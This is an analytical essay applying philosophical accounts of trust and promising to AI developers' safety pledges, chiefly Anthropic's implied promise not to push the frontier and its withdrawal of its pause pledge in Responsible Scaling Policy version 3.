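If the next model tests badly, which is when the hospital most needs a report, the chance of getting one is nearer 25% than 75%. But if the hospital goes further and treats every report as its own domain, because every model is different, the next report belongs to a domain with no trials. The rule then gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 50%, the same estimate as for someone who knows nothing about the developer.

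Pledges are therefore best grouped by the reasons developers kept or broke them, which often differ within a single subject. Capabilities and safety evaluations belong in the same public report, yet all 16 White House signatories disclosed the first and only five the second, presumably because capabilities help to sell the model and safety evaluations may not. "Sharing information on risks" also covers practices that need to be judged separately. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for it, partly because it had agreed to let a US government institute test its models. Yet OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, so an official could not rely on the full marks as assurance of hearing about an accident. By contrast, the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think belong together, although they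 concern different models almost a year apart, because both depended on what counts as a new release.

A developer's defenders can abuse this freedom by shrinking the domain after each failure until the failure falls outside it. They can say that the company is trustworthy about reports, except those on experimental models, and except those on updates to existing models. The hospital can protect itself by setting the domain before it looks at the record, according to what it will depend on. If its staff can use experimental models, its domain is timely reports on every model that the public can use, and Google's late report counts as a failure.

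Failures of motive also tend to recur across subjects, while failures of competence are mostly confined to one, since different subjects take different skills. A company that gives up one safety commitment because a product needs the resources will face the same temptation wherever safety and products compete. OpenAI's treatment of the superalignment team is therefore some evidence about whether it would delay a launch to finish a safety report, although compute and reports seem to have little in common. It is almost no evidence about whether the report would be accurate.

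## Can people count on a pledge that was only implied?

The hospital discussed so far could read a written pledge and decide for itself what to depend on. Most people whom a reckless release would hurt have never read a developer's policies. Others relied on something a developer's staff told them in conversation that isn't in any policy. Both groups test the first of Jones's three places, because it is unclear whether they count as trusters and what a developer owes them without a written promise.

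### Who counts on safety pledges

| Who | What they may do because of a pledge | What they can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Take a job they would otherwise refuse | Resign or speak out |
| Customers | Build the developer's models into their work | Change supplier, at a cost |
| Investors | Put in money, sometimes partly for the mission | Sell their shares |
| Governments | Put off legislating | Legislate, usually slowly |
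| Rivals | Make and keep a similar pledge | Drop their own |
| The public | Campaign less, or give the matter no thought | Protest and vote |

Employees may have the most at stake. A researcher who joins a developer because of its safety policy gives it years of work, and that work makes the models stronger whether or not the developer keeps the policy. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on an Anthropic researcher who resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

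Rivals are an unusual case of trust because they expect no goodwill from each other. But a company that delays a model because it expects a competitor to delay too is counting on that competitor in Jones's sense, since it will lose sales if the competitor doesn't. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how this can go wrong when one company loosens its commitments, because development then speeds up, which gives the others a reason to loosen theirs.

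### People who have never heard of the pledge

A farmer who has never heard of Anthropic plants an orchard that will take ten years to bear fruit. Her plan assumes that nobody will use an AI model to start a pandemic in the meantime, although she has never thought about it. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones says that people count on things "whether consciously or not", so the farmer is counting on developers.

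She does not trust them, though. In a note to the same article, Jones suggests that to trust someone is to expect that your dependence will itself give them a motive to do what you depend on them for. The farmer doesn't expect this of any company. But Jones accepts that a party can be trustworthy to people who don't trust it, so the farmer can still fill the truster's place in the definition of trustworthiness. The words "were A to do so" also let people who are not yet counting on the developer fill that place.

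It doesn't follow that a broken pledge wrongs the farmer in the way it wrongs the hospital. She was counting on being safe, and she would have the same complaint against a reckless developer that had promised nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out, we owe everyone a duty not to harm them, but we owe the duty to keep a promise only to those we promised. The pledge affects her through other people. If legislators leave dangerous models unregulated because developers have promised to withhold them, they are relying on that promise partly on her behalf. A developer that then drops the promise can't excuse itself by saying she never knew about it.

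Jones's account has a harder problem with the public. She requires a trustworthy party to recognise, at least roughly, what people are counting on it for. A developer can ask the hospital, but it can't ask several billion people, and they need different things from it. The farmer may need it to go slowly, while a patient with an incurable cancer may need it to hurry. The developer can't work out what to do from the fact that people are counting on it until somebody decides whose dependence matters more, and Jones's definition gives no way to decide that.

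### Commitments without a promise

Hawley's colleague with the lunch made a commitment without formally promising anything. Metapsychology's *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of her book, traces such commitments to social conventions, norms and mutual expectations. Because of these, a friend is entitled to be annoyed with a guest who accepts a party invitation and then can't be bothered to go.

But a truster can't create a commitment alone. If a blogger decides that OpenAI will never release a model in August, and books his holiday accordingly, OpenAI doesn't wrong him by releasing one. Jones agrees that failing to live up to unsolicited trust need not be a fault, because trust can be an imposition. But she adds that richly trustworthy people, who reliably signal what others can count on them for, indicate that such trust is misplaced and invite the other person to withdraw it, rather than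 ignoring it. OpenAI could hardly do this for one blogger, but it could if thousands of people shared his belief.

AI companies are too new for settled norms about what a chief executive's remark to an investor commits the company to, which makes Hawley's account hard to apply. T. M. Scanlon offers a more exact test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He treats breaking a promise as one case of a wider wrong, which is misleading people about what one is going to do, and he proposes four principles:

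| Principle | When it applies | What A must do |
|---|---|---|
| M (manipulation) | A wants B to do something and could get it by raising a false hope of something in return | Not raise the hope |
| D (due care) | B might reasonably form a false expectation about A's conduct and lose a lot by relying on it | Take care not to cause it |
| L (loss prevention) | A has caused such an expectation, on purpose or through negligence | Take reasonable steps to prevent the loss |
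| F (fidelity) | A has deliberately given B an assurance that B wanted, and both know it | Do what B expects, unless B agrees otherwise |

Principle M, which Lee reproduces in *Scanlon's Principle M*, covers outright tricks. It applies only when A does not intend to do what B hopes for and can foresee that B will suffer a significant loss.

Principle F comes closest to an ordinary promise, although it never mentions one. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, A must intentionally lead B to expect something. A must also know that B wants to be assured of it, try to give that assurance, and have good reason to think the attempt has worked. Both parties must know all this about each other, which rules out an eavesdropper who becomes hopeful after overhearing A. A then has to perform unless B consents otherwise or A has some special justification.

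According to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, the other principles let A warn B about the mistake or compensate B for the loss, while F requires A to perform the act. F also applies when B would have done nothing differently. In Scanlon's example, a man asks you to promise not to reveal an embarrassing secret. None of his plans depend on your silence, but he wanted assurance and you gave it.

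Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace objected in 2003 that Scanlon's account of promising is circular. B normally expects A to keep a promise because A is obliged to keep it, but on Scanlon's view A is obliged only because B expects it. They solve the problem by appealing to the social convention of promising, which gives B an independent reason to believe A. That convention helps less when nobody used the word "promise". The listener then needs some other reason to believe the speaker, such as the speaker's past conduct, and hearing what the speaker currently intends is not enough.

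If the obligation comes from people's expectations, as expectation theories hold, then a company that has broken its word so often that nobody believes it seems to owe nothing when it gives its word again. Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood avoid this problem by basing the obligation on the *invitation* to trust, whether or not anyone accepts it. That seems the better rule for developers, because it stops a company from escaping its obligations by becoming notorious and bases them on what the company did rather than on what its audience hoped.

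### Would Anthropic push the frontier?

For several years, many people who worried about AI believed that Anthropic would not "push the frontier", meaning roughly that it would not release a model more capable than any its rivals had already released. On this understanding, Anthropic could study powerful models without speeding up the race to build them.

Very little of the implied pledge was in writing. In a 2023 blog post, Anthropic said it did "not wish to advance the rate" of progress in AI capabilities, which expressed a wish but set no limit. The company's conduct was more persuasive. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that shortly before ChatGPT came out, the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be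 the company that started a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that compared this restraint favourably with OpenAI's conduct.

The rest of the evidence is testimony, some of which Mowshowitz collects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026):

- *Dustin Moskovitz*, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei with the belief that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".
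- *Gwern Branwen*, who writes about AI, reported a similar impression from his own conversation with Amodei.
- *Ruben Bloom*, of the forum LessWrong, wrote that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him that the company "commits to not push the frontier". They offered this as a reason to worry less, while justifying their own part in the race.
- *Robert Long*, a philosopher, described only a "strong impression they gave off and benefited from", which the company's official position did not strictly entail. He also asked whether this was a fair description.
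- *A researcher who later joined Anthropic* remembered its strategy differently. He had understood that it would think carefully about when to release models, and never that it would refuse to advance the state of the art.

Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company who also runs LessWrong, concedes that the evidence is largely private and therefore looks ambiguous from outside.

The more independent these accounts are, the more they support one another. Suppose we start with even odds that Anthropic's leaders gave such an assurance, and that each of three accounts is three times as likely if they did as if they did not. Three independent accounts would make the odds 27 to 1, or about 96%. If all three came from a single story that spread through a close-knit community, the odds would be only 3 to 1, or 75%. Mowshowitz allows that there may have been "a lot of telephone games". But Moskovitz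 and Branwen were both describing their own conversations with Amodei, so rumour can't explain everything, though their hopes may have affected what they heard.

In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3, saying the new model family "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Some defenders said Claude 3 was only comparable to a model that OpenAI had released a year earlier. That defense no longer held by April 2026, when Mowshowitz described Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's coding tool, Claude Code, as "very clearly the frontier".

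Mowshowitz says he had shared the belief, and that people made major life decisions because of it, including how much to support Anthropic. This is testimony too, and he doesn't name the people. Moskovitz certainly invested, but it is unclear whether his beliefs about the frontier were the reason.

Mowshowitz also saw no sign that anyone at Anthropic had corrected the record. People who complained were told that the company had made no such promise. In an answer a year after the Claude 3 launch, Amodei still cited the delayed first release as evidence of Anthropic's values but did not say whether similar restraint still applied.

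### What the listeners could claim

Nothing here shows a breach of Principle M. Anthropic did hold Claude back, and it may have meant to follow its plan but changed it once ChatGPT had started the race anyway.

Principle F fits the conversation between Amodei and Moskovitz best. An investor who worries about a race wants assurance, and a chief executive can speak for his company in a way that an employee chatting with a friend can't. The answer depends on whether Amodei was giving an assurance or describing his current strategy. David Owens's theory of promising suggests a way to tell. He thinks a promise gives the other person authority over what you do, so if you promise me a lift home, I have the right to require you to drive. It is hard to believe Amodei meant to give Moskovitz that authority over Anthropic's launches. But Moskovitz remembered a "commitment" and Bloom remembered the word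 "commits", and people don't usually use those words for a plan they feel free to change.

So the case for a broken promise is uncertain. The case under Principles D and L is stronger because neither requires a promise. If Bloom's account is right, employees were using the belief to calm people's worries, so the company's leaders had good reason to know that it existed and that people might act on it. Before Claude 3 came out, they could have published a paragraph saying that Anthropic now intended to compete for the lead and that anyone who had heard otherwise should no longer rely on it.

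Anthropic could reply that the Responsible Scaling Policy gave fair notice. From September 2023, the policy tied the company's progress to its own safeguards rather than to its rivals' position, so a careful reader could infer that Anthropic would lead if its safeguards allowed. This reply is reasonable for people who were deciding whether to join or invest after that date. It is weaker for those who had already decided, because the policy didn't mention the belief they had relied on and so gave them little warning that it might be wrong.

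Principle L also requires a significant loss, and the losses here are unusual. The early investors' returns give them little ground for complaint. The people with the best claim are those who joined the company, or chose not to campaign against it, because they thought it would stay behind the leading developers. They can't get those years back, and a company could hardly compensate them.

Anthropic's defenders say these listeners inferred far more than anyone had said. Companies change their plans all the time, and most people discount what companies say about the future. The defenders argue that these listeners, often frightened of an AI race, badly wanted one developer to behave well and so treated a passing remark as a vow. They add that a company can't deny every hopeful theory about itself, and that if it gets into trouble for each loose statement of intent, it will stop telling outsiders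 its plans.

This is a good defence against the charge of breaking a promise. It is weaker against the charge of bad signalling, since the belief lasted for years, employees reportedly spread it, and it was useful to the company and easy to correct. By Jones's standard, a richly trustworthy party invites people to withdraw misplaced trust. If the testimony is even roughly accurate, Anthropic did not meet that standard about the frontier, whatever Amodei's exact words were. That judgement would change if there were clear evidence that the company had warned the people who relied on it.

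### Safety as a brand

A company can also raise expectations through its general reputation. At the Council on Foreign Relations, its president, Michael Froman, suggested to Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. In response, Amodei cited the delayed release and years of research into how models work internally that had no commercial value at the time. He also cited the Responsible Scaling Policy, which he said other companies had followed within months. He contrasted Anthropic's record with that of some competitors and added that "so far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well".

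This was a fair description of the written commitments. The lapses Anthropic had disclosed by then were mostly small, and its pause pledge was still in force. But Amodei was also offering the company's reliability as a reason to rely on it, and on Clark's view, that is how a business comes to owe people something. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge about a year later. The phrase "fingers crossed" conveyed to the audience that a commitment might fail, but not which one.

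The most prominent attack on this reputation, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that build better ones, while racing to build it first. They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

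Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Kolodny and Wallace, who criticised Scanlon's theory of promises, also signed. Other signatories include campaigners for a pause in AI development and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

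This breadth, though impressive, is weak evidence that Anthropic betrayed anyone. Verdon presumably never counted on Anthropic to slow down, and some signatories work for other AI companies. A former employee who joined because of the pause pledge would be a better witness to betrayal than a Nobel laureate who never relied on it.

The charges also vary in strength. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's safety branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to build self-improving AI. One reply draws on the belief, which the departing researcher attributed to Anthropic's staff, that somebody will build such systems anyway. A company that believes this can consistently fear them and want to be first. Readers may find this unconvincing, but Anthropic is hardly hiding its ambition. According to Constantin, one of the charges is that the company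 advertises self-improvement to investors as an advantage.

The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges, which doesn't fit the biggest change. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, thanked it for announcing in advance that it would not keep them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as Anthropic dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If she was right, critics should have been hearing less about safety from the company by November, but the signatories were still complaining about the branding.

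The charge about branding is the most relevant to trust. A reputation for being "the safe AI company" isn't limited to any particular domain, so it encourages employees, officials and hospitals to expect good conduct in whatever matter concerns them, though Anthropic's record is much better on publishing information than on restraint. The signatories' conclusion, "not a safe AI company", is also too general for a hospital to judge from it whether it can rely on the next safety report.

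Rich trustworthiness depends on accurate signals, so good safety reports may not be enough to make Anthropic richly trustworthy if its reputation also leads people to count on it for restraint. A developer with a broad reputation for safety would have to tell people which parts of that reputation not to rely on.

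## Did Anthropic break a commitment when it dropped its pause pledge?

Anthropic never published a promise to stay behind its rivals, but it published the pause pledge. People therefore argue less about what anyone heard Anthropic say than about what the pledge required and whether the company could withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026, when it replaced the whole Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version.

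Nobody has shown that the pledge required a pause before that date. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in his personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that in his opinion Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. Critics accuse the company of withdrawing a promise before it became hard to keep, which is harder to judge than releasing a dangerous model without the promised safeguards.

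### The wording, version by version

The early policy matched safeguards to dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, required at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights of a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the pledge to the first version of the policy, from September 2023. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency". It gave the example of a "clearly bad actor" whose reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe, where AI would help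 to stop it.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, had a much wider exception, which no longer required a rival to be malicious. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

But the exception was in a footnote. On the first page of version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would not have learned that rivals could affect the commitment.

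Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. The recommendations now include security against theft by hostile states. Anthropic intends to argue for the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | How rivals' conduct mattered |
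|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | If it lacked adequate safeguards for the next level | Possible exception in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | As before | Possible exception if a rival neared a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | In two situations that depend on its rivals | Decides whether Anthropic has a duty to delay |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, with a note that it remains free to pause at other times | As in 3.0 |

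### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and the riskiest models it uses internally, estimates the overall risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. If the company goes ahead largely because rivals would impose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned models defends eight claims, lists the argument's limitations, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

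Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

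The nearest thing to the old pledge is in an appendix about competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic undertakes to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- *It has a clear lead.* If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
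- *Its competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if the burden on Anthropic would be no greater than it was on the competitor, but it doesn't promise to delay anything to do so.

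Neither situation covers the race that people fear most, in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell. Without that information, it would have had to keep the strong safeguards under the old policy, but it can keep the weaker ones under the new policy.

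The condition about careful competitors is also hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all four have them is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they do.

Later versions changed less. After readers asked for clarification, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to strongly consider a pause.

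Version 3.4 also loosened one of the new promises. In February, Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and noted that they could object if the public version was misleading. In July, it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with the rest seeing a minimally redacted version. A fast-growing company has good reasons to restrict sensitive information, but the original promise lasted less than five months.

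The threshold for a highly capable model also changed. Anthropic now considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, if a year's progress used to be equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, doubling the rate would make it equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

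These details became important in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to have rather than those it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The appendix about competitors may therefore soon determine whether Anthropic has to delay a model.

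### Pledges that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment binds only if a stated condition holds, and other developers had used rivals' conduct as a condition before Anthropic did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they do little good unless everyone uses them. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

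OpenAI's clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's version 2.0, but with more conditions on its use. Google's is closer to version 3.0. To see why the difference matters, suppose two evenly matched developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model *unless* the other presses ahead. Both start by holding back and continue until one presses ahead. Now suppose each promises to hold back *only if* it has strong evidence that the other is doing the same. Both can keep this promise without ever holding back, because each is waiting for the other.

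Karnofsky regards the new appendix mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and doesn't claim that it solves this problem. He thinks its benefits and downsides are both fairly small. He also doubts that developers are like two prisoners who would both prefer to cooperate, because he believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

### The case for dropping it

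Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that pauses alone may only let careless ones set the pace, and lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it could not meet some of its higher requirements alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

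The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to act in February. The company wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", and the existing exception would have covered it if it did. Karnofsky considered keeping the pledge until Anthropic needed the exception, and doesn't think this would obviously have been wrong. He preferred the rewrite partly because staff would otherwise have worked from two incompatible plans. He also feared that using the exception would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. But a company could easily learn the same lesson from the rewrite, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use it as an excuse.

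Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement is stronger. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a ruinous pause. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The evidence was unclear enough that such pressure could have influenced the findings. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished there were newer models.

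Anyone who promises to do something against their own interest if they find X has a reason not to find X. Anthropic responded to this problem by dropping the pledge to pause. It could instead have kept the pledge and let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, although it argues that outside review is still experimental and few suitable reviewers exist.

Karnofsky also thinks modest goals lead to better results, just as a runner goes faster when chasing a personal best than a world record. Anthropic met its red-teaming goal early, which supports his view. But Anthropic chose its goals partly because they were achievable, so meeting them is little evidence of what it would do if safety required something much harder.

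Finally, he denies that a pause was ever the purpose of such policies. He helped METR design them in 2023, and he and METR hoped they would push companies to prepare safeguards, give regulators practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He always expected revisions and dislikes how people came to treat the policy as a "sacred cow". To the complaint that a company can revise such a policy at any time, he replies that this revision took a year of hard work.

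Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more favourable as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They think the last option was best, because being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow. They were less troubled than others partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they also say that a pause would have been a far stronger warning to the world than a report can be, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own performance. It could, for example, have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals.

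They add that a company which blames collective action ought to campaign hard for regulation. Anthropic's conduct on this has been mixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by its chief executive, proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, but still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A month earlier, the campaigner Nathan Calvin had criticised the company for a leaked draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Calvin's complaints included the loss of the unilateral commitments, and that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

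### Staff who had called it binding

Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was binding itself so that it could not change course later, and he holds the company responsible for that impression. In the comments below his post, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. They often said so when he complained that Anthropic had broken its word about advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. They told him that assurance might have been vague, but the policy was explicit and he should hold the company to it.

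Habryka cites an exchange with the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger replies that he was answering somebody who thought the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He says that it did, and that he never claimed Anthropic couldn't change the policy. Habryka responds with the analogy of a website that assures a worried user it is committed to never sharing private messages. A week later, the website uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy, and sends the messages to strangers.

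The analogy is unfair in one way, because the website exposed messages the user had written under the old policy, whereas Anthropic changed its policy before any model was known to have triggered a pause. But like the user, who can't take back his messages, a researcher who joined the company because of the pledge can't take back her years of work.

Habryka also describes people outside Anthropic who relied on the pledge in their plans. Some favoured racing to build powerful AI before China did. When he objected that China would steal it, they answered that Anthropic had committed to security that would prevent this. He had been telling the company's staff for years that they could not achieve such security, and says they dismissed him. Karnofsky now thinks Anthropic could have met the higher requirements in the time it expected to have only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by doing something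 almost as drastic.

This testimony comes from a critic, who may best remember the conversations that annoyed him. But Karnofsky's concession supports the general picture, as does Williams and Freund's judgement that Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

The dates also count against the company. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. Three months later, in version 2.2, Anthropic described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Perhaps he had not yet persuaded his colleagues, but anyone who took a job because of version 2.2 was relying on a pledge that one of the main people working on the policy already wanted to abandon. Jones's standard of rich trustworthiness includes knowing when to lower people's expectations, and by that standard Anthropic should have warned them.

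### Breach, revision, release and notice

An everyday promise can illustrate the different things Anthropic might have done. Suppose a friend promises to drive you to the airport on Friday. If he stays in bed, he has breached his promise. If he had said "unless my boss calls me in", and she does, he is using a right he reserved. If you tell him you would rather take the train, you have released him. If he calls on Tuesday because his car has broken down, he has given honest notice that he can't do it. You can then book a taxi, but the notice doesn't cancel the promise, and you might fairly expect him to help with the fare.

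As far as anyone has shown, the conditions for a pause had not been met when Anthropic dropped its pledge, so Anthropic did not breach the pledge by failing to pause. But a promise can fail before it comes due. Contract law often allows one party to treat an agreement as broken once the other announces that it won't perform. The pledge was not a contract, but its purpose was to assure people about what Anthropic would do in a future crisis, and they lost that assurance when Anthropic withdrew it.

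Anthropic's best defence is that it had reserved the right to revise its policy. That right must have limits, because "I will drive you unless I change my mind" is not a commitment. Habryka says the staff he spoke to explained the right as a way to improve the policy as they learned more, and never told him that the pledge depended on other companies doing the same. Extending the testing interval from three months to six fits that explanation. Removing the pause fits it only if the pledge was a means of reducing risk in general, as Karnofsky sees it, and not an assurance that Anthropic would stop. The phrase "a public commitment not to train or deploy" supports reading the pledge as an assurance.

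Under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, the people who were given an assurance can release whoever gave it. The policy's rules let the board approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the board is part of the company that made the promise, and a promiser can't release himself. The trustees are better placed to speak for the public, but they have only a right to be consulted, and the public has no part in choosing them. Employees could have released Anthropic from what it owed them if it had asked them and they could have refused without risk to their careers.

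Governments are a more plausible answer, because Anthropic made them a version of this promise in Seoul, when it agreed to hold back any model that posed an intolerable risk. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to go ahead with a model that poses significant risks in absolute terms if it adds little to the risk rivals already impose. The company could reconcile the two by counting only the risk it adds when deciding what is intolerable. That would change the Seoul promise considerably, and Anthropic should first ask the governments that received it.

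No company can get consent from several billion people, but it would be absurd for a promise to the public to last forever for that reason, however harmful it became. A fair substitute for consent would be a public draft, time for objections, and a reply to the people who had relied on the old wording. Anthropic showed previews to selected readers, and Karnofsky describes the many questions they asked. But Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, so everyone else could comment only afterwards.

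Anthropic did give honest notice, but inability explains only part of what it announced. The pledge required the company either to have the safeguards or to stop. It may well have been unable to build security that would defeat a hostile state, but it was able to stop. At the end of November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. In February it gave notice that it no longer thought it should promise to stop.

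Anthropic broke a commitment when it withdrew its pause pledge. Nobody had released it from the pledge, and its own exception did not yet cover its reason for withdrawing. Withdrawing openly and in advance was much better than waiting until a model crossed the threshold for a pause and then concluding that it hadn't. Whether a trustworthy company might have done the same remains an open question.

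### Would a trustworthy developer have done it?

Hardin's account explains the timing best. In 2023 Anthropic was a smaller company, regulation seemed likely, and a strict policy helped it impress officials and recruits. A pause was a distant possibility. By 2026 regulation had stalled, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The pledge was now more likely to constrain Anthropic and less useful to it, so a company acting on its interests would drop it. The account is much less helpful on whether anyone has a right to complain, especially people who aren't Anthropic's customers.

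On Jones's account, a party can let people down and still be trustworthy if their dependence was a compelling reason for it to act but a weightier reason prevailed. Competition seems a poor candidate for that weightier reason, because Anthropic knew about it when it wrote the pledge. But Karnofsky mainly argues that a lone pause would leave the world no safer, and perhaps less safe, not that it would lose Anthropic sales. If the public was depending on Anthropic to reduce the danger, rather than specifically to pause, dropping the pledge might even have been a response to that dependence.

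This defence works for people like the farmer, who never heard of the pledge and wants only to be safe. But the employee who joined because Anthropic said it would stop, and the strategist who assumed that nobody would steal its models, relied on the pledge itself, so the defence fails for them. A trustworthy person who faces conflicting demands like these doesn't ignore the demand he ends up not meeting. He looks for an option that lets nobody down, and if there is none, he warns people early and tries to compensate them for what they lose. Anthropic explained itself at length and offered the Risk Reports as partial compensation, but it gave people little warning, and it could have kept the pledge and its exception for a while longer.

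Karnofsky's post gives some evidence of how much this dependence mattered to Anthropic. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, with some friction but without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad. For Jones, though, someone counting on you is itself a reason to do what they are counting on, which is close to the presumption Karnofsky wants to remove. If Anthropic as a whole reasoned as he does, it didn't treat people's reliance as compelling. But the post is one person's account, and the board may have seen the matter differently.

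Hawley's account first requires a commitment, and Anthropic's own words show that it made one. In version 3.0 it wrote that the previous policy had "committed" it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description ignores the footnote, but a company can hardly describe its old policy that way and then deny that people were entitled to rely on it.

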